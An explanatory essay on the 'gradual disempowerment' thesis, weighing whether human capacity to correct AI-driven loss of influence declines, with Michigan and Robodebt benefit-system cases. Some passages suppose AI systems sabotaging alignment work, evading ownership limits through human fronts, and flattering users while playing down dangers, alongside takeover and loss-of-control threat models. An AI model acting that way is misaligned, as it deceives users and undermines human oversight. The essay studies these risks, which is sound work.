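# Whether the capacity to correct declines as AI gradually disempowers people

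## What it takes to correct a gradual loss of human influence

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as a contrast to the more familiar scenarios in which AI systems abruptly seize control. In their account, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply, and those choices could add up to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the institutions people depend on.

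Voters can replace a government, regulators can tighten a rule, courts can void a scheme, and unions, journalists and experts can push all of them to do so. A slow loss of human influence seems to give these correctors time to reverse it, but they would also be among those losing influence, and may grow weaker as the process continues. Whether slowness still helps then depends on what they need to succeed and which of those things AI affects.

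In October 2026, Shaun Raviv observed in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a CBS News story about gradual disempowerment, that big technology companies now seem to release a new AI assistant almost daily. Several executives had by then endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons, according to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). AI is also used in decisions about who gets public money. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, uses it to evaluate requests for advance approval of certain treatments. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) criticise this practice in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*.

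### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, and that two kinds of influence keep them doing so.

Explicit influence is what people exert on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, or going on strike. Implicit influence comes from institutions' need for people to run them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workforce healthy and educated, whoever won the last election. A ministry staffed by people will probably include a few who would object to an unlawful order or leak it. Nobody designed these dependencies as controls, and they work even when no one is thinking about them.

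Deliberate influence and influence that comes from being needed overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, like voting, but it works only because the employer cannot run the plant without the strikers. If the employer no longer depended on them, the workers would keep the legal right to strike, but it would lose most of its force.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a historical version of the point in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He called liberal democracy an "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Historians could dispute this explanation because it gives little weight to the people who demanded the vote or the ideas that moved them. The distinction holds either way, since it requires only that dependence on people be one of the things that keep institutions responsive to them. It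 is hard to measure how much that dependence matters because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, no one has ever seen a society without it.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks while their circumstances stay the same or improve. Suppose a household's income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold, with nearly all of the growth going to businesses that AI systems run and supply. The household can buy twice as much as before, but its share of total spending has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was, and its influence over what the economy produces has fallen by roughly as much.

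In absolute disempowerment, people have too few resources, and too little influence over the institutions that allocate them, to be sure of necessities such as food or housing. This could happen even while someone or something else owns enormous wealth.

Absolute disempowerment hurts, so people who suffer it know that something is wrong, though they may have little power left to act. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because it can feel like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth could mask the shift in economic power, and the usual measures of welfare, such as income or life expectancy, would not reveal it. A person whose life improves every year has no obvious reason to complain, and may reasonably think that a smaller share of a much larger economy is a good bargain. The bargain looks worse if having a smaller share also leaves the person unable to renegotiate later.

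### Competence, leverage and coordination

Raymond Douglas, a lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote a 2025 paper with Cotton-Barratt, *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, about threats that wear down the capacity to respond to them. The paper divides that capacity into reasoning, implementation and coordination. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do. Someone with depression who misjudges what help is available has lost some of it. Implementation capacity is the ability to act on the problem, which a country loses when bombardment destroys the factories it would need to rearm. Coordination capacity matters for groups, whose members may each see the problem but be unable to rally the others, as when political polarisation has damaged trust.

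For the correction of AI's effects on society, these translate into three parts of the capacity to correct:

- Competence is the ability to notice a problem, understand it and work out a remedy.
- Leverage is the ability to make others comply, because they need one's labour, taxes, votes or consent.
- Coordination is the ability of many people who see the same problem to act on it together.

Leverage is narrower than what Douglas and Cotton-Barratt mean by implementation, which also includes the practical ability to make a correction. For example, a regulator may have full legal authority over a company but lack the engineers to carry out a remedy. The narrower term is useful because the worry about gradual disempowerment is largely about whether those with power will still have to listen to other people.

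The three parts are not fully separate, and Douglas and Cotton-Barratt do not present this division as the only possible one. A single event can damage all three, such as the loss of telecommunications, which they give as an example. But one part can also fail while the others keep working, as an ordinary case of bad administration shows.

### A city that wrongly refuses benefits

Suppose a city uses an automated system to decide claims for housing benefit, and the system refuses many claims that it ought to approve.

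Somebody has to notice wrong refusals before they can be corrected. Each claimant sees one refusal and may not know whether it was a mistake. A caseworker who handles hundreds of files might spot a pattern, as might a legal-aid lawyer who hears the same story every week. An auditor with access to the records could measure the error rate. All three need to see many cases and know the rules well enough to tell a wrong refusal from a right one.

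Staff can raise the alarm. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reported that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs said a tool meant to speed up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Outsiders have a harder time detecting problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the US government in March 2026 for information about Medicare's AI programme. According to Cohen and Guariglia, who work there, the records it obtained showed delays and denials of care as well as reports of harm to patients. The group campaigns for legal limits on automated decisions, so it is not a neutral source, but CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reported similar problems in June.

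Competence also includes working out what went wrong. Michigan offers a close parallel to the imaginary city, although its system, MiDAS, falsely accused people who had claimed unemployment benefit of fraud. The software used logic trees, chains of fixed if-then rules. A claimant who failed to return a questionnaire could be found to have committed fraud for that reason alone, according to the court summary in Justia's *Public Benefits Opinion Summaries*. The system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Anyone who could read the rules could see the fault, but investigators of a large neural network have no comparable list to read.

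People who know about the fault also need the power to get it corrected. In the imaginary city, the mayor could switch the system off, and the council could cut its budget. Voters have leverage over both. A court can order a change, if officials obey courts. The city has leverage over the company that supplies the software because the company wants to be paid, but that leverage shrinks if the city has no other way to process claims. Claimants have the least leverage because they need the city's money far more than the city needs anything from them, so they usually have to rely on a court, a newspaper or an elected official.

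People who rely on the courts for leverage can wait years for a remedy. Michigan's unemployment agency turned off automatic fraud rulings in August 2015. That year, people it had accused of fraud sued over the seizure of their pay and tax refunds without due process. The state announced a settlement in 2022 (State of Michigan, 2022), and a court approved the $20 million deal in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement covered about 3,000 people.

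Correcting a system also requires people to act together. A claimant who wins an appeal gets one claim paid, but the system keeps refusing others. To change the system, caseworkers who know the pattern have to reach lawyers who can sue or council members who control the budget, and claimants who have never met have to join a common case. Organisations make this much easier. The plaintiffs in a related Michigan suit included individual claimants, the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

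Even if everyone in a city agrees to turn off the software, someone still has to decide the claims. If the city has dismissed its caseworkers, it must either hire and train new ones before the shutdown or leave people unpaid in the meantime.

Public bodies do abandon automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. Carnegie UK (2022), which co-published the work, counts 61 of them. Because the study covers only cancelled systems, it doesn't show how many faulty ones are still running, so it gives no rate of correction. It does show that correction is an ordinary event in countries where courts, newspapers and civil servants still have their usual powers.

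### Noticing, wanting to act and succeeding

The claim that society would not let gradual disempowerment go very far, which skeptics often make, assumes that people will notice the harm, want to act on it, and succeed when they do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, criticize arguments for catastrophe for often treating evidence for one step as evidence for the whole path. Arguments for recovery likewise need evidence for each step.

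Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government calculated welfare debts by income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging assigned them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no income. This could produce a debt the person did not owe. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

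Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme ran from 2015–16 until 2019, even though tribunal members ruled against income averaging in numerous cases and oversight agencies held several inquiries. An article by the law professor Terry Carney helped prompt the responsible department to seek legal advice, and in August 2018 the department's solicitors delivered a draft that found income averaging impermissible. The Canberra Times reported from the findings of the later royal commission that officials never had the draft finalised and never acted on it. By then the people best placed to stop the scheme were competent to do so and knew of a serious legal problem, but they continued it.

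Those who did want to act failed at first. A test case reached the Federal Court in 2019, but the government cancelled the debt just before the hearing, so the court had nothing to decide. It took a second case to have the scheme ruled unlawful, according to University of Sydney (2023). Peter Whiteford, a public policy scholar writing in The Conversation, credited the remedy to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. Correction still took about four years, even though none of these had been weakened and the technology was arithmetic that a tribunal member could check by hand.

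Researchers disagree about the middle claim, that people will want to act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as protest and changing attitudes. If that is right, people are more willing to act than the scenarios suggest. Jedlička also expects the resulting conflict to redirect or even reverse the spread of AI. Whether opposition would succeed needs separate evidence, because even a large and angry movement may have nothing its opponents need.

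People can correct a gradual loss of influence without taking back every task they have delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet that definition while people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the systems they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this standard, a city that lets software decide housing claims has given up little if it can still cancel the contract and return the files to caseworkers. A city with no caseworkers and no other supplier would have the same legal right to switch the software off, but doing so would force it to stop paying benefits.

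## The case that correctors weaken along with what they must correct

Kulveit and colleagues worry that whole societies could end up like the city that dismissed its caseworkers, because replacing people with AI would both cause the damage and remove the means of repairing it.

The argument has four steps:

1. To change the course of a society that is going wrong, people need the capacity to correct it: competence, leverage and coordination.
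2. They have that capacity largely because economies, states and cultures depend on their work and cooperation.
3. AI reduces that dependence.
4. So people's capacity to correct shrinks as AI spreads, while the harm that calls for correction grows.

Duvenaud put the second step more briefly in the 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

### Why institutions need people, and whether AI changes that

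Correction takes capacity, almost by definition. A harmful system can collapse by itself, say because it costs too much to run, but people need some means to change it deliberately. The claim that these means depend on people being useful is historical, and it is harder to establish.

Duvenaud's evidence is that even very bad governments have had to keep most of their people alive and working. The North Korean government, for example, has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Duvenaud also cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who says Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because musket armies had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants. The elite disliked the idea but gave in to military competition. Duvenaud suggests that this process could run in reverse, but one case can't establish that. A state may keep its schools long after the original reason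 for them is gone, and Norway and Saudi Arabia treat their citizens very differently although both are rich in oil.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues overall, but doubts that states respond to people because of the taxes they pay. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that ordinary people already have little influence, and that what they have comes from what they could do if the state ignored them, such as strike, rebel or stop turning up for work. Influence that depends on taxes would fade as taxes on wages shrink as a share of state revenue, but if it depends on the threat of revolt, people might keep some of it after most of them had lost their jobs, as long as armies and police forces still needed human recruits.

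AI may also differ from earlier machines in what it replaces. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2026), says that the motors of the 19th century replaced muscles, while electric circuits made human brains more useful by carrying information over long distances. Large organisations employed many more literate people, and Myerson thinks this growing middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can do the work of those people. If employers pay less for human intelligence, people have less reason to invest in their own education, and a company may prefer to train a machine because a newly skilled employee can demand higher wages. People would then lose competence as well as leverage. Myerson treats all such predictions as informed speculation, and proposes taxing AI to subsidise education. But that tax would itself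 be a correction, and governments may become less willing or able to pass it as people lose power.

Many economists would object that people will always find paid work. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is worse than a machine at every task can profitably do the tasks where the gap is smallest. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks employing people could be more trouble than their work is worth, and points out that nobody wants to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. Even if people keep finding work, they will have little leverage if machines could easily replace them.

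### Disempowerment spirals

If AI does weaken the people who would restrain it, it could then weaken them further. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Douglas and Cotton-Barratt describe a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat reduces the capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and reduce that capacity further. They offer this as a possible explanation for why people don't just stop something once it gets bad enough.

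Douglas and Cotton-Barratt include HIV among their examples. The virus destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and patients die from infections that would normally be minor. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think most spirals do similarly broad damage. By analogy, a society that had lost the capacity to correct its use of AI might also cope badly with a pandemic or a war.

They also describe a city that slowly falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt the police and build a reputation that silences opponents. Each success makes the next one easier, because investigators have less evidence and fewer honest colleagues, and residents who would like to resist cannot tell who would join them.

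Gradual disempowerment is closer to the virus than to the criminals, who weaken the city on purpose. Nobody has to plan the decline of unions or regulators, because companies and agencies can cause it just by replacing people whenever that saves money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a loop in government in which officials delegate more as human capacity falls, and capacity falls further as they delegate.

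Early in a spiral, people may still be able to get the threat under control. The critical threshold is the point after which they no longer can, at least without outside help. Suppose a city has 100 honest investigators when a gang forms, and 20 of them could break it up. A few years later, the gang has driven out 40 investigators and grown so much that defeating it would take 80. The city still has 60 investigators, but it passed its critical threshold once it had fewer than it needed to defeat the gang.

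This is why Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think the threshold typically comes well before the worst harm. A cult member may become too isolated and dependent to leave while they still have some money and a few friends outside. A country at war may lose too much industry to make weapons long before it surrenders. They conclude that people should spend less effort analysing how a catastrophe would end and more on containing problems early, while that is still easy.

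Mowshowitz makes the same distinction with the poker term "drawing dead," which describes a player who is still in the hand but cannot win, whatever card comes next. He quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. Mowshowitz found this plausible and added that the point of no return might already have passed with the release of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose weights anyone could download.

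But if people could cross the threshold without noticing, claims about where it lies are hard to test. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt accept that people usually won't be able to pinpoint it. That uncertainty is a good reason to act early, and also a reason to distrust anyone who is sure it is too late.

### Why the economy, culture and the state may not check one another

A spiral in one part of society would be less dangerous if other parts could stop it. For example, voters could get the government to tax companies that replace workers, or a culture that valued human work could shame those companies. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why such checks may fail.

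One argument is that economies, states and cultures can influence one another just as effectively against human values as in support of them. A state can regulate companies, but companies can also lobby the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to spend some of that profit on winning favourable laws and public opinion. If this works, they will make more profit and have more to spend on further influence.

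Another argument is that using one system to restrain another shifts the burden without removing it. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People no longer depend on employers but now depend on the state for nearly everything, so it matters far more that the state keeps serving them. Duvenaud told Wiblin that someone who can work can rebuild after losing everything, but someone who lives on capital alone may never recover. The same is true of someone who lives on state payments.

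In the 2025 essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit calls it a "shell game" when people pass the burden of correction from one system to another. When told that workers may lose their economic power, people reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they reply that democratic culture will keep it accountable. When Kulveit raises doubts about culture, they point back to the economy or the state. Each reply is reasonable if the other systems still work. Kulveit presents this as a subjective account of conversations, so it is evidence of how people argue but little evidence of how institutions will behave.

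The last reason is that the same incentives act on all three systems. A newspaper, a ministry and a factory can all cut costs by replacing staff with AI, so they may all come to need people less at about the same time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) links humanity's past resilience to having many parts that did not all fail in the same way. In Michigan, for instance, people falsely accused of fraud could turn to a court, a union and a legal non-profit, none of which relied on the agency's software. If the union had already lost its members and the non-profit its donors because of automation, the accused would have had fewer places to seek help.

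The first two reasons do not establish that correctors will weaken. If economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, their influence on one another could help keep them that way. A state that answers to voters could protect wages, and well-paid voters could keep the state responsive. Shifting a burden onto the state is also fine if the state can carry it. The case therefore depends mostly on the claim that economies, states and cultures all face the same incentive to replace people. That seems likely for companies in competitive markets, but it is less obvious for juries, parliaments and churches, which exist largely so that people can take part.

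### Noticing without being able to stop it

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily." Even people who saw the problem clearly might find it harder than before to organise against it. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to protect its citizens' representation, and AI could give that state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. Anyone who refused to replace people with AI would also risk losing out to competitors who did.

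Duvenaud compares this to companies that grow more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone involved has seen it happen elsewhere and can see it happening again. Duvenaud also expects political candidates to promise that humans will stay in charge and then find no workable way to slow automation. Voters could repeatedly elect such candidates without getting what they voted for.

Mowshowitz argues that people who doubt the world can coordinate to pause AI development should doubt even more that it can limit deployment. A pause would mainly bind the few who build the most advanced models. Once those models exist, every government, company and individual has a reason to use them, and limiting deployment would mean restraining all of them. Mowshowitz thinks this would take far more restrictive and widespread controls than preventing the models' development.

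Rules requiring human oversight face the same pressure. The human who signs off on a decision may not understand it and may know that the AI system usually decides better. Employers will probably replace someone who keeps objecting, because the objections slow everything down. AI systems could also get around limits on what they may own by paying people to act as fronts, and Mowshowitz expects plenty of people to take the offer.

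This is a strong argument against expecting a general limit on deployment, but a weaker one against smaller limits. A pause in development requires nearly all the leading developers to stop, but one city can refuse to automate its benefits office whatever other cities do. Competition also varies between institutions. An exporter that keeps more staff than its rivals may go bankrupt, but Michigan's unemployment agency had no competitors when it stopped making automatic fraud rulings. Limits may therefore last longest in courts, schools and public offices, where many correctors work. Mowshowitz could reply that states compete too, and that a government under military or economic pressure will not keep such limits for long.

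### Whether capacity must fall

The argument combines a claim about the past, that people's capacity to correct has depended on their being needed, with a forecast that AI will reduce that need. Evidence could count against either. Even if both are true, they show only that one support for this capacity is weakening, and others could grow. Duvenaud told Wiblin that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would help people see what is happening and act together, and that it is "not at all clear" which force will win. Human influence may run out before coordination improves enough to protect it, or people may learn to coordinate while they still have influence.

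Duvenaud nonetheless puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wiblin. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen in other ways, so the figure does not measure how likely this argument is to be right.

In the interview, Wiblin also observed that people without jobs would have more time to protest than ever, and AI systems to help them. Duvenaud agreed, and expects governments to take away political freedoms for that reason, since constant agitation by a third of the population could bring a state down. On this account, people's power to make trouble rises before it falls, and it falls because a government cracks down. The crackdown would be visible and would come when people were unusually well placed to resist it. Wiblin doubted that international competition would be fierce enough to force governments into it while their citizens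 still had wealth and an interest in defending their rights. So even if governments gradually come to need people less, people's leverage may not decline gradually, and there may be an open struggle before they lose it.

### Threats that people overcame

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt write that they "don't have a tight argument" for their boldest claim, that most existential risks, including most of those from AI, work somewhat like disempowerment spirals. They reason that humanity now has a fair amount of control over its surroundings and would not want a catastrophe, so it must lose some of that control on the way to one. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, because people lose control in any catastrophe they did not want, including a sudden one. Showing that a catastrophe is a spiral also requires evidence that each loss of control made the next more likely.

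The examples raise a further problem, because people often recover from such loops. Depression makes it harder to seek treatment, yet many people with depression get better. Some people leave cults. Drugs can now stop HIV from destroying the immune system. War kills soldiers and destroys factories, but one side usually wins. An argument that any threat which weakens its opponents must defeat them would wrongly rule out these outcomes.

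Douglas and Cotton-Barratt do not go that far, since they allow for recovery before the threshold and outside help after it. Outside help matters in several of these recoveries. The drugs that help a patient come from outside the immune system, and a cult member may leave because a relative keeps calling. Humanity as a whole has nobody outside it to help, but a country that automated its government too quickly might get help from neighbours that had not, and a ministry in trouble might get it from a court that still employed people. The more evenly AI spreads, the less of this help there would be, and it may spread evenly if every institution faces the same incentives.

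Defenders of the argument can also point out that most earlier threats left people needed, and many increased the need for them. A war kills workers and soldiers, but it makes the government depend more on the survivors, who can ask for something in return. If AI can do the work and the fighting, the survivors of a future crisis may have much less to bargain with. The comparison with HIV or organised crime cannot show whether AI will remove the need for people.

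## The case that visible harm brings its own correction

A threat that weakens people may also alarm them, and they may act while they still can. Several writers expect this to happen with AI and think forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave it out.

### Dealing with problems as they emerge

The researcher Tom Davidson argues for a version of this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), notes he describes as "very rough." In his view, preparing in advance for an AI takeover, or a coup by a small group using AI, is urgent because people might recognise it only when it was too late to stop, and whoever was behind it would fight back. Gradual disempowerment takes longer, and in the versions Davidson has in mind nobody is sabotaging the response. People could therefore study the problem as it developed and deal with it much more effectively than they could today.

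Michigan's fraud software shows how waiting can help. Before the system ran, a legislator would have had to guess which rules would go wrong. Two years later, the state had tens of thousands of cases to examine, although that evidence came from harm to the people the system had falsely accused.

Davidson also expects a strong response because people could use powerful AI to help them, as long as its goals did not conflict sharply with theirs. Their incentive to act would grow with their losses, becoming extremely strong if everyone faced absolute disempowerment. Davidson concludes that work on gradual disempowerment can wait, while takeovers and coups need attention now.

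Someone could accept Davidson's advice to wait and still think gradual disempowerment quite likely. His argument requires only that an hour of work will achieve more later, when people know more and have better tools. He would be wrong if people lost something by waiting that later work could not replace, such as the power to impose a remedy.

He also expects some harms to correct themselves without new policy. If AI-made entertainment exploits people's psychological weaknesses, the people it harms will visibly do badly and lose status and economic influence. Others will then copy the people who are flourishing.

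### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasts of slow catastrophe may be too gloomy because of a more general bias in forecasting. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. He calls this sleepwalk bias, because the forecaster expects society to sleepwalk into trouble. One of his examples is Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Others include predictions about resource shortages and the Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits. He thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

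Schubert suggests two main causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and people often confuse predictions with warnings. Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts, but only a 10% chance if people respond as they probably will. The 50% figure is accurate as a warning about inaction, but it is too high as a forecast.

A mistaken forecast of disaster may still be useful. Few people will worry about what would happen if nobody acted, because they know that somebody will. An unconditional prediction of disaster is more alarming, and may prompt the work that prevents it. Schubert thinks this could be why people make such predictions. If *Gradual Disempowerment* persuades governments to protect human influence, its forecast may later look foolish because they acted on it.

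In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett criticised AI forecasts for what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity." One of his examples was a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills, and that harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grew more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

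Barnett expected AI rules to become stricter and broader as the technology advanced. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. One sign he cited was President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so early attention does not guarantee lasting rules. Barnett worried more about bad regulation than about government inaction. His example was a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful.

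Schubert presents sleepwalk bias as only one consideration, which others might outweigh. He made this clear when a commenter compared it to the cartoonist Scott Adams's rule that humanity always avoids a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Another commenter pointed out that testing the idea would require a representative sample of past warnings, and that climate change had arrived despite many of them. Schubert also warned that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating. If everyone expects somebody else to deal with gradual disempowerment later, fewer people will be ready to do it.

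He later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- People cannot easily observe it, or cannot tell whether it will happen.
- It is too remote from voters' immediate concerns.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party leaves the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Gradual disempowerment does well on speed, as Davidson says, but badly on the next three. A shrinking share of a growing economy is easy to miss or put off worrying about, and competition discourages anyone from holding back alone.

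Schubert's list also includes no disaster that weakens the people trying to stop it. The Y2K bug strengthened the programmers who were fixing it, because employers needed them more.

### The opposition that forecasts leave out

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes in more detail how people might resist. He blames the one-sided feedback in gradual scenarios on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He criticises both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses.

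Interpretation is one thing he finds missing. People act on what they believe is happening, and this can have large effects even when they are wrong. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers hear that it is in trouble and withdraw their money. Similarly, laid-off workers may blame AI for a manager's mistakes and join a campaign against it. People can also react to harms that have not happened yet. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point where reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If that happened, correction could begin well before people had lost much influence.

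Jedlička also expects people to organise, as they have against earlier machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–1812 to protest against power looms, and protesters in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834 destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance today, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and union action in creative industries, where the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they could grow, especially if they combined with anger about surveillance or censorship.

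Differences between political systems might also prevent a single worldwide decline. Jedlička thinks the European Union's workers' rights and social security could soften the effects of job losses, while China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. But slowing AI doesn't necessarily preserve people's influence over it, since a ruling party could restrict AI tightly without giving its citizens any more say.

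Finally, when people feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value, they want to get it back, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Jedlička suggests that AI systems that look after people could provoke reactance if they seem controlling or intrusive. He adds that other people may become attached to these systems and prefer their company. Together with workers and investors who depend on the AI industry, they could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who defend it. Anyone trying to limit AI would then face organised opposition from other people.

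These arguments make a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but they do not show that the opposition would win. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressed uprisings can strengthen the existing order. He uses the historical cases as rough guides and warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier dangers may not escape AI that is smarter than people. Kulveit and colleagues could also cite the Luddites, who noticed a threat to their livelihoods and acted together at great effort, yet failed to stop the spread of power looms.

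Jedlička notes that *Gradual Disempowerment* briefly considers revolt and assumes that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about how strong the resistance would be.

### Whether people would feel the loss

People have a motive to resist only if they know they are losing something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not recognize a cultural loss, because culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changed what people found beautiful or worth defending, they would experience this as a change in their own tastes. No one would feel that a freedom was under threat, so there would be no reactance.

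Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Davidson's notes. Davidson expects consumers to keep culture on course because they choose what to watch and read. Kulveit answered that culture largely shapes what consumers prefer, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what they choose.

This worry is hard to test, because a contented public is consistent both with the worry and with nothing being wrong. It also applies less to other kinds of loss. *Memetic Capture* itself treats economic and political disempowerment as recognisable in principle, and someone who has lost a job, for example, can notice the loss without a theory of culture.

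Even people who feel the loss and have a strong incentive to reverse it may be unable to. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud says that North Koreans would have changed their government long ago if they had almost any say in it, or if the state had not browbeaten or deluded them.

Davidson's argument from incentives is also strongest if everybody loses, which he considers unlikely. He thinks it more plausible that a few people would keep power. They might gain from the change, and the majority who wanted to reverse it would have less power to do so.

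### How good the helping AI has to be

Davidson also relies on AI to strengthen the response, so his argument depends heavily on alignment, or how reliably AI does what people want. He thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a risk when alignment is mediocre, meaning that AI systems have no plan to seize power but persistently serve people's interests somewhat badly. Systems that secretly sought power would pose the more familiar danger of a takeover, while very well aligned systems could warn people and help them stay in control.

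Davidson doubts that this middle state would last. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could work on alignment for years while disempowerment unfolded. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, they could help build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. Otherwise, the work might stall because the systems sabotaged it or had no interest in its success beyond earning a reward. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this lack of interest, since the systems would have no reason to hide it. He accepts that mediocre alignment might persist anyway.

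A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that companies might know how to align their systems and still not do it, because competition would push them to use less safe systems if those performed better. Kulveit questioned whose wishes the AI would follow. He expects AI systems inside institutions to serve the institution's interests, even over those of the people nominally in charge. A benefits agency could have a perfectly obedient AI system that gave no help to claimants who challenged the agency's decisions.

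Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined companies selling AI that flattered users and played down long-term dangers, because customers preferred it and honest warnings made the companies look bad. He found this story "more convincing than I expected," but still thought it unlikely. Companies need AI to be truthful wherever someone can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. He later commented that AI advisers seemed more likely to give too little warning of relative disempowerment than of a future in which everyone died. This is a large concession, because relative disempowerment is also what people are least likely to notice without help.

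### What can wait

Davidson's advice to wait also depends on how much time people will have. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and that people cannot always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems. At that pace, about 40 years' worth of technological change would occur in the four years it took to correct Australia's Robodebt scheme. Disempowerment could be slower than a coup and still happen too quickly for courts to correct it.

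Even so, some decisions are better left until later. Nobody knows enough today to say how a mostly automated economy should divide its income, and people who have seen one will probably make better choices. But they will need evidence and legal authority, and someone has to secure those in advance. For example, reviewers cannot measure an automated system's error rate years later if the agency that used it never kept the case files.

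## The case that a few people keep the power to correct

AI might leave most people unable to correct anything while owners of capital, heads of government and AI executives keep as much control as before. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that this could happen without anyone seizing power, because people at the top could let markets and competition take influence away from everyone else. But he doubts that they would lose control too if AI developers had solved alignment.

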